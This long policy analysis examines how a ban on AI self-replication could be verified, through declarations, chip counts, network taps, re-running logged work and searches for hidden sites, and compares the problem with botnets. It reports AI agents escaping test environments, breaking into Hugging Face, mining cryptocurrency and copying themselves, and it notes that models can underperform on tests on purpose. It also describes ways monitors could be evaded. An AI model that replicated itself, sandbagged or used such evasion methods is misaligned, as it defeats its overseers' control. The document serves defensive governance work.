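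Coverage of unreleased models is also weak. The AI Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's framework covers models inside the company only "in some cases". The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased and was being tested at the time. A government would want to know about a similar escape within hours, but lawyers could argue for months about whether it had to be reported.

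The laws also depend heavily on the companies' own rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that company frameworks were a foundation for both laws and for New York's RAISE Act. According to CIO Dive's summary, California requires developers to disclose their risk management protocols. A company that has no replication threshold can therefore comply by publishing protocols without one.

Neither law sets up a channel between governments. If a model escaped from California into Chinese data centres, its developer would report to a Californian emergency office, which has no duty to tell the Chinese government. A direct channel for AI incidents between the United States and China could carry a warning much faster, provided the two governments had already agreed on what counts as an incident.

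Companies can report only the incidents they notice. Constantin writes that OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated the model. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and requires about 20% more computing power, a substantial increase. Even so, a trillion-weight model can be transferred over a fast connection in under 15 minutes.

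Some developers will also prefer not to report escapes. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, OpenAI has declined to share security incidents in the past. A ban would make developers more reluctant if reporting an escape meant admitting to a violation. The treaty could reduce the penalty for anyone who reported within a day and helped find the copies, and raise it for anyone who stayed silent.

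### A one-page return

A return under a replication ban should ask for numbers and names that another source might contradict. An existing international questionnaire for AI developers includes the kind of question to avoid, asking whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. One company answered "yes" in a return published in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, and nobody could disprove that answer.

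The figures below are for an imaginary country with a medium-sized AI industry.

| Item | Entry for the year | What others could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre AI chips | 180,000 at the start, 41,000 bought, 8,600 exported or scrapped, 212,400 at the end, at 14 listed sites | Chipmakers' sales, customs records, electricity use |
| New models above the training threshold | 2, with developer, date and number of operations | Company announcements, notices to the European Commission |
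| Replication experiments | 3 series at 2 laboratories, with at most 40 copies on 60 named machines | Published papers, the machines' owners |
| Closed models held outside the developer's own sites | 4 models, 9 holders, names in a sealed list | Contracts, later inspections |
| Incidents | 1: an agent installed a model on 11 unassigned machines, and staff deleted the copies after 6 hours | Reports from cloud companies and foreign governments |
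| Corrections to last year's return | 1 site with 300 chips, omitted by mistake | Last year's return |
| Responsible official | Name and address, with a duty to answer questions within 10 days | The official's answers |

The last row addresses the worst fault of the Biological Weapons Convention's returns, which is that nobody has the authority to ask about a discrepancy. The corrections row lets an honest government admit a mistake before others find it. A country with no large data centres could complete the whole return in an afternoon.

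The government would give the treaty body a mathematical fingerprint of its list of holders but keep the list itself. If a dispute arose, the government would reveal the list, and anyone could check whether it matched the fingerprint. A match would prove that the government had not changed the list, but not that the list was complete.

Companies already collect much of this information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on internal monitoring, the security of weights and the isolation of models during tests. Its purpose is to argue that the risks are acceptable, though, so a treaty body would still have to ask for the counts. Anthropic's policy also requires that at least 200 employees see the complete report, including whatever the company removes before publication. A treaty should copy this rule, because a false declaration is harder to sustain if 200 employees have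 read it.

### Watching the researchers

A more intrusive approach is to keep track of people. The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, aims to prevent superintelligence, partly by restricting research that could lead to it. Article IX describes how governments would check that nobody was doing this research.

Each country would have an agency that stayed in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, told them which work was forbidden and punished violations. It would also run a secure system for reporting forbidden discoveries made by accident. An international body, the ISIA, could interview researchers, track where they lived and worked, and place permanent auditors in high-risk organisations. The ISIA would report its findings to an Executive Council, keeping as much personal and secret information confidential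 as possible.

Experience with biological weapons supports part of this plan. Vladimir Pasechnik told Western governments more about the Soviet programme than they could have learned from any building, and confidential interviews might give other insiders a safer way to talk. The number of people to follow at the frontier might also be manageable. A note to the draft cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous amount of compute to develop a frontier model.

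That figure is little help with replication. Installing a downloaded model on another machine is ordinary work for a software engineer, and the Qwen models have done it without an engineer. An agency that tracked everyone able to set up such an experiment would be tracking a large part of the software industry.

The more obvious objection is that tracking scientists would infringe on their civil liberties. Officials would record the jobs and movements of people who have broken no law, perhaps for the rest of their careers. Courts in many democracies might not allow this. An authoritarian government could easily track its scientists, and could use the same records against dissidents or coach the scientists before an interview.

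The penalties could also discourage the reports that the system needs. The notes suggest that countries might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A researcher whose model unexpectedly copied itself would then have to trust officials to believe it was an accident, and might decide it was safer to delete the copies and say nothing.

For a replication ban, embedded auditors look more promising than tracking people. An auditor working inside a laboratory could learn which tests it normally runs, compare them with its notices, and ask about an unexplained machine on the day it appears. But the draft reserves such auditors for selected organisations, so they would not cover a hobbyist with a gaming computer.

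## What could inspectors establish inside a data centre?

Inspectors admitted to a declared data centre could count its AI chips today. With equipment that engineers are still developing, they could also learn roughly how heavily the chips had been used, and for what. Showing that none of the chips had run a forbidden copy would be much harder. Researchers designed most of the proposed methods to catch a company training a large model, which takes thousands of chips for months, while a forbidden copy may need eight chips or only one.

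Two long surveys cover most of these methods. Scher and Thiergart estimate how soon each could be ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sorts them into six "layers": security features inside the chips, taps on the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Ideally each layer could expose a violation alone, so a cheat would have to get past all six. The paper limits its conclusions to activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

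### A thousand chips unaccounted for

If inspectors could account for 99% of the chip time at a site with 100,000 AI chips, that would be very good for a treaty on training. The missing 1% is equivalent to the work of 1,000 chips. At about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second each, 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's law.

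For a replication ban, the same 1% is a serious gap. Those thousand chips could run 125 copies of a model that needs eight chips, or 2,000 copies of the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B. To rule out even one eight-chip copy, inspectors would have to leave less than 0.008% of the site's chips unaccounted for, which requires far more precision than they needed to notice Iraq's surplus of growth medium.

Baker and colleagues expect a small deployment to fit within the sensors' margin of error, and they doubt that interviews or whistleblowers would reliably reveal something so few people need to know about. They think chip features and network taps might work better, because these could in principle show where a model's weights are and what every copy is doing.

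*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors. It argues that if each chip in a data centre has its own monitor, a violation that uses eight chips is no harder to detect than one that uses 8,000. If the monitors leave doubt, inspectors can have the building's electricity cut off.

The argument is sound, since the 1% gap comes from measuring the site as a whole. But it needs a monitor that works on every chip, and nobody has one that would withstand a determined government. The argument also covers only specialised AI chips, not gaming cards or ordinary processors. Cutting the power would certainly stop a forbidden copy, but it would also stop all lawful work in the building, so a government would be very unlikely to agree to it over eight suspect chips.

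### Counting chips and sealing racks

Counting is the simplest method. The owner registers every AI chip, and inspectors visit and ask to see a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the registered chips is missing and the inspectors check *k* of them, their chance of finding at least one missing is about 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. At the site with 100,000 chips, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of detecting a removal if 1,000 chips were missing, but a 2.4% chance if only eight were.

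Between visits, cameras and seals can show whether anyone has moved the chips, and nuclear inspectors already rely on cameras that reveal tampering. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a registry in less than a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites a four-level scale for AI audits. The top level combines short-notice visits with hardware tests and continuous checks for deception, and the scale's designers consider it not yet feasible.

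An accurate chip count makes it harder to move registered chips to a secret site, but it does not show what the chips are doing. An unbroken seal shows that nobody has opened the rack, but it cannot detect a forbidden copy, which would arrive over the network.

Chips could also confirm their location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would limit how far away it could be, because no signal travels faster than light. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought a secure version was at least two years away. The main danger is that someone extracts the secret key a chip uses to identify itself and uses it to have a different chip answer in its place.

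Governments have another reason to want location checks on chips. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes them as a key proposal for stopping chips from being smuggled past American export controls. Money for export enforcement might therefore fund much of the development before any replication treaty exists.

### Accounting for chip time

Knowing how many chips a site has, inspectors could ask what each of them did all year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report twice a year how much computing each customer has used, based on billing records and the logs that assign chips to customers. The calculation is

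operations = top speed of a chip × utilisation × active time × number of chips.

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's top speed that a job achieves, and it is the easiest figure to falsify. If the chips at the 100,000-chip site ran at 40.4% of their top speed and the company reported 40%, it would hide the output of 1,000 chips. Inspectors could not detect this by counting chips, because none would be missing.

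Independent sensors would make it harder to hide undeclared work. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, sensors record power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals, and analysts compare the readings with the declared jobs. A job that ran suspiciously slowly or used too much electricity could be a sign of hidden work. Engineers could fit the sensors to existing chips, but keeping the margin of error small might require one for every chip, or millions worldwide. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. The analysis also has unsolved problems, such as predicting how much power an honestly declared job should use.

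Scher and Thiergart consider a rougher use of power readings, to tell whether a chip is training a model or running one. They think this would be difficult against a government trying to fool the test. Even if it worked perfectly, it would be of little use for a replication ban, because the chip is running a model whether the copy is forbidden or lawful.

### Thirteen minutes or a thousand days

Another method is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and only a slow link to anything else. Such a group can answer users' questions, which requires sending little data over the slow link, but can't contribute efficiently to a large training run. They think this would require only modest changes to existing equipment.

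This limit is designed to let inference continue, so it would not stop a forbidden copy from running, but it could make copying the weights out of the site very slow. The one-terabyte file that crosses a ten-gigabit link in about 13 minutes would take 1,000 days to leave a site limited to one gigabyte a day, which gives inspectors plenty of time to notice. The limit protects large models much better than small ones. Qwen3.6-27B, stored at half a byte per weight, would be out in two weeks, and because it is an open-weight model, people could get it elsewhere.

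A limit of a gigabyte a day is also too low for most businesses. A busy chip can produce about 2,000 tokens a second, or about 700 megabytes a day at roughly four bytes of plain text per token, so the limit would cover the output of only one or two chips. That would be enough for a vault that stores backup copies or a laboratory that tests dangerous models. A site that serves the public would have to send out far more data, and inspectors would need to know what was in it.

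Network taps are meant to show inspectors what is happening inside a data centre. A tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it, and Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can add taps to any existing AI data centre. But the traffic contains customers' conversations and company secrets, which the host will not hand to a foreign inspector.

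*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this. A device on every cable out of the site computes a short mathematical fingerprint of the data passing through. The company keeps the data, and the inspectors receive only the fingerprints. They later pick some of the fingerprints, and the company has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspectors.

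The number of checks follows the same formula as the count of chips. With 3,200 random checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of detecting that a company has misreported 0.1% of its records. If only one record in a million is false, which is closer to the case of a single stray copy, the same checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it. Inspectors could improve their chances by concentrating on unusually large transfers, though someone trying to hide a transfer would presumably keep it small.

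Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, even with this design, a company in full control of a very large cluster could hide data in its models' ordinary answers. In the worst case, the company could get a one-terabyte model out in under three days. The researchers expect that making the answers exactly repeatable would greatly reduce this leak. The design does not cover hidden messages sent into the site, so somebody could still send instructions to a copy inside it.

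No one has yet demonstrated the device in hardware, although the team expects a first version to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. It would work only if the tapped cables were the only way for data to leave. A one-terabyte storage drive fits in a pocket, so guards would also have to search people.

Taps at the edge of the site also miss copies that move between machines inside it. Engineers could put more taps between the chips, but the most thorough version would require redesigning the proprietary hardware that connects them. A small model that fits on one chip sends no data to neighbouring chips while it runs, so a tap would have to detect the model's file arriving or its answers leaving.

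### Re-running the work

Inspectors could check a company's logs by repeating some of the logged work. They would choose a few jobs at random, run the same model on the same input on a computer they trust, and compare the results. A company that had invented an innocent job to cover a forbidden one would have no matching result to show. If the logged jobs are genuine and account for nearly all of the site's chip time, little is left for unlogged work.

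When inspectors re-run a model on the same question, it can give a slightly different answer, because chips round off numbers and the order of the calculations varies. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat can exploit that tolerance. This problem is shrinking. Cankaya and colleagues report that in April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that makes a large model's results exactly repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

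*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, combines re-running with network taps. The taps would record enough to identify each forward pass (a single step of running a model), which hardware ran it and when. Several computers of different makes would then re-run a sample of these passes, so that a hidden flaw in one computer would not spoil the result. Inspectors would also have the chips' memory wiped to remove anything undeclared.

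If this worked, it might expose even a copy on a single chip, but it would not show whether anyone had approved the copy. If an agent had started the copy with a stolen signing key, the re-run would still match the log, because the log would accurately record what the chip did.

Two small companies began building pilots in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a re-running system with network taps on a single rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its findings, including failures.

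Both descriptions come from the companies building the systems, though Lucid acknowledges that much remains to be done. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* grades several components "not on track", including the security of the re-running computers, the installation of taps, and physical audits. Test attacks on the re-running method had not started. The company wants the main components to have undergone such attacks in a working data centre within 18 months. Until then, a cautious government would have little reason to rely on them.

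### Security features in the chips

A chip can be built to start only with approved system software, a feature called secure boot. The approved software could sign a certificate for each job, recording which model ran and on what data. According to Baker and colleagues, this would show a chip's work more clearly than any outside sensor could, since inspectors would not have to infer it from power readings or network traffic.

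Chips could also help to contain a closed model. A developer would encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could decrypt them. If the encryption held, an unauthorised copy could not run on any other machine, which verification alone could not ensure. This would not help with open-weight models.

Present chips are probably not secure enough. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD technology of this kind. Chipmakers also tend to put speed ahead of security, and a hardware flaw usually can't be repaired after manufacture. They estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Existing chips may be secure enough against a careless company, but verification under a treaty has to work even if a government is helping the cheat, perhaps with the chip designer's cooperation.

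### Talking to the staff

Interviews need no new technology, and they are well suited to checking whether a person really approved a copy, which is hard to establish with machines. An inspector can ask the engineer named on an approval what they thought they were approving. Two people who have invented a story may also contradict each other on its details.

Interviews with staff are more likely to uncover large projects than small ones. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited as contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and any of them might talk. A small deployment may involve only a handful of well-vetted people, and if an AI system copied itself unnoticed, no employee would have anything to reveal. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between inspectors and staff, so that a government could not simply prevent whistleblowers from contacting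 inspectors.

It also raises the possibility of requiring companies that use AI systems for engineering work to train those systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. This might catch a human who ordered an agent to spread. It would be a poor safeguard against an agent that spread on its own, because the system expected to report the violation would be the one committing it.

### Fifty visits to five hundred sites

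Inspectors could not be everywhere. Suppose a treaty covers 500 declared sites, five of which are in violation, and inspectors visit 50 chosen at random. The first violating site has a 450 in 500 chance of being left off the list. If it is, the next has a 449 in 499 chance, and so on for all five. The chance that the inspectors visit at least one is

1 − (450 × 449 × 448 × 447 × 446) / (500 × 499 × 498 × 497 × 496) ≈ 41%.

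If five of 500 sites were in violation, inspectors would have to visit 184 sites, chosen at random, to have a 90% chance of including at least one violator. If only one site were in violation, 50 visits would have a 10% chance of including it. For *N* sites, *V* violators and *n* visits, the chance of including at least one violator is 1 − C(*N* − *V*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

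Inspectors can visit a site where a violation is taking place and fail to recognise it, as happened at Al Hakam. If they recognise a violation half the time, the chance of detecting one falls from 41% to about 23%. That chance might still deter a government, particularly if the inspectors return every year.

A copy can disappear before inspectors reach it, so the main purpose of a visit would be to check the equipment that keeps records between visits. If a network tap had been running since the last inspection, someone who deleted the copy could not also delete the fingerprint of the traffic that brought it in. A tip from an insider would help further, because inspectors would know which site to visit.

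### What a host could keep covered

A company would refuse to let inspectors take away its weights, its training methods or its customers' conversations. A defence ministry would also refuse to reveal what it uses AI for, and possibly how much computing it has. Having to disclose where the chips are may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, even though this helped the other side to choose targets.

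Managed access, as used in biological inspections, could carry over to computing fairly well. A biological sample that answers the inspectors' question may also reveal a valuable strain, whereas a computer in a sealed room can compare two files and report only whether they match. The table shows how such rules might apply to a replication ban.

| The inspectors' question | What the host may hide | What the host must provide |
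|---|---|---|
| Are the registered chips here? | Cooling design, cabling, screens, customers' names | Serial numbers in racks that the inspectors choose |
| Is this unlisted file a copy of a closed model? | The weights of both | A sealed computer's answer, "same" or "different" |
| Did the chip do the job in the log? | The model, the input and the output | "Match" or "no match" from a re-run |
| Did somebody approve this copy? | Unrelated code and messages | The signed approval, and an interview with the person who signed it |
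| Is a military hall running copies that have spread from elsewhere? | The purpose of its work | Chip count, power readings and fingerprints of incoming traffic |

The measure in the last row would be the hardest to negotiate, and even full cooperation would produce weak evidence. Inspectors might establish that no data the size of a known model had entered the data hall, but not who had approved the copies already running there.

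Managed access would still depend on a cooperative host, as it did in Russia. A host can say that a rack is broken, or that its contents are too sensitive even for the sealed computer. The treaty could limit such exceptions, but at a site with 100,000 chips, a 1% limit would again exempt 1,000 chips, enough for 125 copies.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes giving up most of the secrecy instead. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, read their messages, code and computing logs, and question employees. The essay argues that this would sacrifice less than it seems, because staff change jobs, spies get in, and rivals already learn much of what the companies know.

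For a replication ban, this would have the same advantage as embedding auditors in laboratories, and it would need very little new technology. But the argument that secrets leak anyway is weaker for weights than for research ideas, because anyone with suitable chips can run a model as soon as its weights leak, whereas a leaked idea can only help a rival build a better model later. A treaty could let inspectors read the logs without giving them access to the weights. The proposal is for companies, and governments might refuse to admit inspectors at all, especially to military sites.

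### Equipment both sides could trust

If the inspectors bring the sealed computer, the host will worry that it is spying, and if the host supplies it, the inspectors will worry that someone has rigged it to report a match. No equipment has yet been tested well enough for rival governments to rely on it for this.

Britain's AI Security Institute has run partial, confidential trials with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology organisation, using security features in existing chips. These features are meant to let two parties combine secret data, run a program both have approved, and see only the result. But a state under inspection might have reason to attack the hardware, unlike a company that volunteers for a trial.

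For a treaty, Baker and colleagues suggest building small "trusted clusters". The inspectors would supply and guard the chips, while the host would control the outer room and everything that left it. If only a yes or a no can leave, a spying chip can secretly send out almost no information. For the many small devices elsewhere on the site, both sides would use the same simple, published design and take apart a random sample.

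The design by Cankaya and colleagues aims to let each side rely only on its own parts. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, let each side watch what the other's parts send. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can use them to pass a hidden message. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum post about a similar design, is labelled a working draft and does not cover secret data centres.

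When a simple yes or no is not enough, someone also has to examine confidential records. A human inspector would remember them, so Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI auditor might examine them instead, after which both sides would wipe its memory. They are unsure when AI systems will be reliable enough. The two governments would also have to agree on which model to use, and each would suspect the other's model.

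### Which ban would inspection serve?

Inspecting a building does little to verify a capability ban, because compliance depends on what a model can do when tested. A trusted cluster could provide secure hardware for the tests, but a model could still perform badly on purpose.

For a conduct ban, inspection would work best on closed models. If the taps, seals and searches all worked, inspectors could be fairly confident that a large model's weights had not left a site. They could establish much less about a small open-weight model running on a single chip there. In either case, they would depend on the company's records to learn whether anyone had approved a copy.

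A duty-of-care ban is much easier to inspect for, because inspectors can gather most of the evidence with existing methods. They could check that the site registers its chips, limits outgoing traffic, requires a signature for each new copy and keeps its signing keys away from its AI agents. They could start an unapproved copy of a harmless model and see whether the staff noticed. They could also ask the operator to shut down one hall without warning, and time the shutdown.

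## Could replication outside declared data centres be found?

A copy outside the declared data centres could be running in a secret government facility, on a rented or hijacked cloud machine, or on a television box in someone's home. Investigators would have a good chance of finding a very large secret facility, and a cloud company can switch off any copy it notices. Copies on household devices are harder to deal with because nobody is in charge of all those devices. Even if investigators found every copy, they might never be able to prove who released the first one.

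### A secret government data centre

A secret data centre would break a duty to declare chips, whatever it was running, so investigators would only need to find the building.

Large sites are visible mainly because of their cooling. Epoch AI, a research group that maps AI data centres, notes in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that the massive chillers these sites need are hard to hide. A site with 10,000 H100 chips gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where an array of cooling towers would look out of place. They cite a test in which Joshua Clymer's software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are weak evidence for a detection limit at that size, and intelligence agencies can probably do better than this software.

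| Evidence | 10,000 chips (10 megawatts) | 1,000 chips (1 megawatt) | 100 chips (100 kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling towers, usually recognisable | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| Electricity records | A large, steady load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have one too | Similar to a large hotel or cold store | Similar to millions of American businesses |
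| Chip sales records | Chips with no known owner could fill about 100 such sites | About 1,000 such sites | About 10,000 such sites |

The last row assumes that about a million chips have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million untraced. Epoch AI had located far fewer chips than it had traced to owners. It looked only for large sites, and had found the buildings that hold about 15% of the chips.

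Sales records are still a useful check on governments. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point, and that inspectors could check samples of the records. Smuggled chips are an exception. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, enough for 14 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each.

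A government could also generate its own electricity, so no power company would have a record of the load. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply. If the site were underground, sensors might detect the digging, but they could not necessarily tell a data centre from any other tunnel. Chips are also becoming more efficient, doing about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. At that rate, work that needs 10 megawatts today would need only one megawatt in about five years, and the site would no longer stand out from space.

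Insiders are probably the best hope of finding a small site. Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, revealed work at its institutes that satellites could not have shown. But fewer people may know about a small site. A large data centre might involve thousands of builders, electricians and suppliers, while a few trusted officers could look after one in a shipping container.

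Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government is trying to hide them. Even with one copy per chip, a site with 10,000 chips could run 10,000 copies of the small open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. Governments could narrow this gap in detection by tracking every new chip from the factory, because hidden sites would then have to rely on older chips, which wear out. Tracking would take years to make much difference.

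### Rented and hijacked cloud machines

A cloud company can see which customer is using each of its machines and can cut the power to any of them. This makes the cloud the easiest place to stop a copy, provided that something alerts the company to it.

Customer identity checks are one possible barrier, and two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include them. They would work best against an AI system acting alone, since every model failed the identity check in the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests. They are much weaker when a person opens the account for the system or an agent has stolen a real customer's password. The checks also have to apply in every country, because a replicator that can choose between providers will use cloud companies that accept anonymous payment in cryptocurrency.

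Bills are harder to avoid. A copy of Qwen3.6-27B needs a chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so 8,192 copies would cost about $200,000 to $400,000 a day. A replicator that paid for its own chips would have to earn that much, and its payments would leave records. One that hijacked other customers' accounts would add to their bills instead. If it rented one extra chip on each account, a small company that normally rents one chip would probably notice its bill double, but a customer with 5,000 chips would see an increase of only 0.02%.

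Cloud companies also monitor their machines for abuse, and this has caught at least one misbehaving AI agent. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which an experimental agent, developed by scientists linked to Alibaba, broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. The cloud company's firewall flagged the activity, which the researchers at first mistook for an ordinary break-in.

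That agent was conspicuous because it was mining and probing the network. A copy that only answered prompts would look like a paying customer using AI chips in the ordinary way. Cloud companies are therefore more likely to catch a replicator while it is breaking into another machine than while it is running on one it has already entered.

Outsiders can learn very little about a cloud company's customers without its help. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it, since some rental agreements are secret. A court can order a company in its own country to hand over customer records, but an investigator from a foreign government would have to ask for them.

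### How three large botnets came to light

Botnets are the best evidence of how well people can find unwanted software on devices they don't own, although the record covers only botnets that someone found.

Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers, appeared on 21 November 2008. Four weeks earlier, Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it exploited, so security experts were already on the lookout. According to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, infected computers checked 250 web addresses a day for instructions. The worm generated these addresses by a formula, which researchers worked out so they could register or block the addresses before the worm's author used them. The author then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the volunteers blocking the addresses had less than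 three weeks to coordinate with more than 100 countries.

They largely succeeded in keeping the worm's author from using the network, which never did much more than sell people fake antivirus software. But they could not remove Conficker, which was still on between 5 and 13 million computers a year after its release. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million infected machines after six years of defensive work, and found that national centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Bekker (2019), in *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned*, gives an estimate that the worm could still control up to 500,000 machines.

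Kimwolf, the TV-box botnet, split off from an older network in August 2025, according to CyberScoop. Researchers noticed it in late October because so many devices were contacting its control server that the server's domain rose to second place in a public ranking of the world's most popular web domains. A week later, the domain overtook Google. *Kimwolf Exposed*, by the Chinese security team XLab, reports that 1.83 million internet addresses contacted one control server on 4 December.

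Kimwolf survived several attempts to shut it down. Unidentified parties took its control domains offline at least three times, and in December its operators began publishing the control server's location on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record that no single company can edit. The security journalist Krebs (2026) reports that it spread more slowly after 2 January, when the security firm Synthient revealed the weakness it was exploiting. American authorities seized its infrastructure on 19 March 2026, almost five months after XLab received its first sample. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts the combined size of Kimwolf and three other botnets disrupted that day at more than three million devices. But Bada's *Boîtiers Android TV* (2026) reports that a new version of Kimwolf had been running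 since February.

The XCPE botnet was built into TV boxes before people bought them. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Google announced the botnet's takedown on 2 November 2026. Google blamed the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong, whose boxes installed malicious software when their owners first switched them on. Google expects the takedown to cut off more than 10 million other devices, including karaoke machines and medical gadgets. Synthient helped the investigation by taking apart an infected box sold under another brand.

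In all three cases, defenders did most of their damage by cutting off the operator's control, and the software often stayed in place. Cutting off control would help much less against an AI replicator in which each copy decides for itself what to do next. Such a system would also lack the kind of busy control server that exposed Kimwolf.

### What a model would add to the signal

A model is harder to hide than ordinary malware in that it has to fill a large part of a computer's memory and keep the processor busy whenever it is working. The Rendon Group notes that the Conficker worm used little of a computer's capacity, because owners notice when their machines slow down. If a model ran on a cheap TV box, films would probably stutter or stop, but many owners would blame the box and carry on using it.

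A 26-billion-weight model stored at half a byte per weight is a 13-gigabyte file, roughly as much data as five hours of high-definition television, so a TV box could download it without looking unusual. Uploading it would be more conspicuous. Sending the file to another home at 10 megabits per second would take nearly three hours, and internet providers could look for such long uploads. A replicator could avoid uploading by downloading a fresh copy from a public site each time.

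Inference could produce almost no internet traffic, because a model running on one device does its calculations there. If several TV boxes in the same home shared the work, their messages would stay on the home network, and the internet provider could not see them. Boxes in different homes would have to communicate over the internet, but at the speed of Anthropic's TV-box experiment they might exchange only a few kilobytes a second, less than a phone call uses.

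Decoys look more promising. Security firms leave deliberately vulnerable machines online and wait for malware to attack them. If one in every 10,000 vulnerable devices were a decoy and a replicator chose its targets at random, the chance that it had hit at least one decoy after infecting *n* devices would be 1 − 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup>. That is about 10% after 1,000 devices, 56% after 8,192 and 90% after 23,000. The real chance might be lower, since Conficker's second version avoided known decoys and an AI agent might learn to recognise them.

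Researchers could learn from a captured copy which model was spreading and how it got in, but they could not use it to recall the other copies. The developer of an open-weight model has no connection to downloaded copies, so it cannot switch them off or update them. A public site that hosts the weights can delete them, which would stop a replicator that relied on that site. But anyone who still had the weights could post them elsewhere, and a replicator that carried its own weights would not need a site.

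### From eight devices to eight million

Suppose that a replicator starts on eight devices and doubles every three days. If nothing slows it down, it will be on 8 × 2<sup>*t*/3</sup> devices after *t* days, which is 8,192 after 30 days and about 8.4 million after 60. The table compares this growth with some existing deadlines and with those in the failed Protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The comparison assumes that somebody notices the replicator on the first day, which is optimistic.

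| Day | Devices | What the rules would require or allow by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Somebody notices |
| 5 | 25 | A developer reports escaped weights to the EU's AI Office |
| 15 | 256 | A developer reports a critical incident in California, unless lives are in imminent danger |
| 30 | 8,192 | A government answers a written question under the Protocol |
| 51 | 1 million | The government's 21 days to invite a visit run out |
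| 58 | 5.3 million | Visitors arrive, if the meeting and the Council's debate took no time at all |

Real consultations have been no faster. After Cuba complained in 1997, the members of the Convention took 56 days to meet, long enough for eight devices to become 3.3 million. The Protocol's investigations would have been faster, giving investigators access to a building within four and a half days of notice once the Council had voted. The number of devices would nearly triple in that time, and almost all of them would be outside the building.

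How far the replicator spreads depends heavily on its doubling time, which nobody knows. Zhou and Freeman say only that it might be days. If the replicator doubled every six days instead of every three, it would be on 8,192 devices after 60 days, about a thousandth as many. Replication would slow when people switched their TV boxes off at night, copies failed, or slow connections delayed the next attempt. Botnets also compete for the same vulnerable devices, as Kimwolf did with at least three others.

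Running out of vulnerable devices would eventually slow a replicator, but only late in its spread. If two million devices were vulnerable, about as many as Kimwolf had at its peak, a standard model of limited growth still gives about 8,160 infected devices after 30 days and 1.6 million after 60. A more capable replicator might then find another flaw and start infecting a different kind of device.

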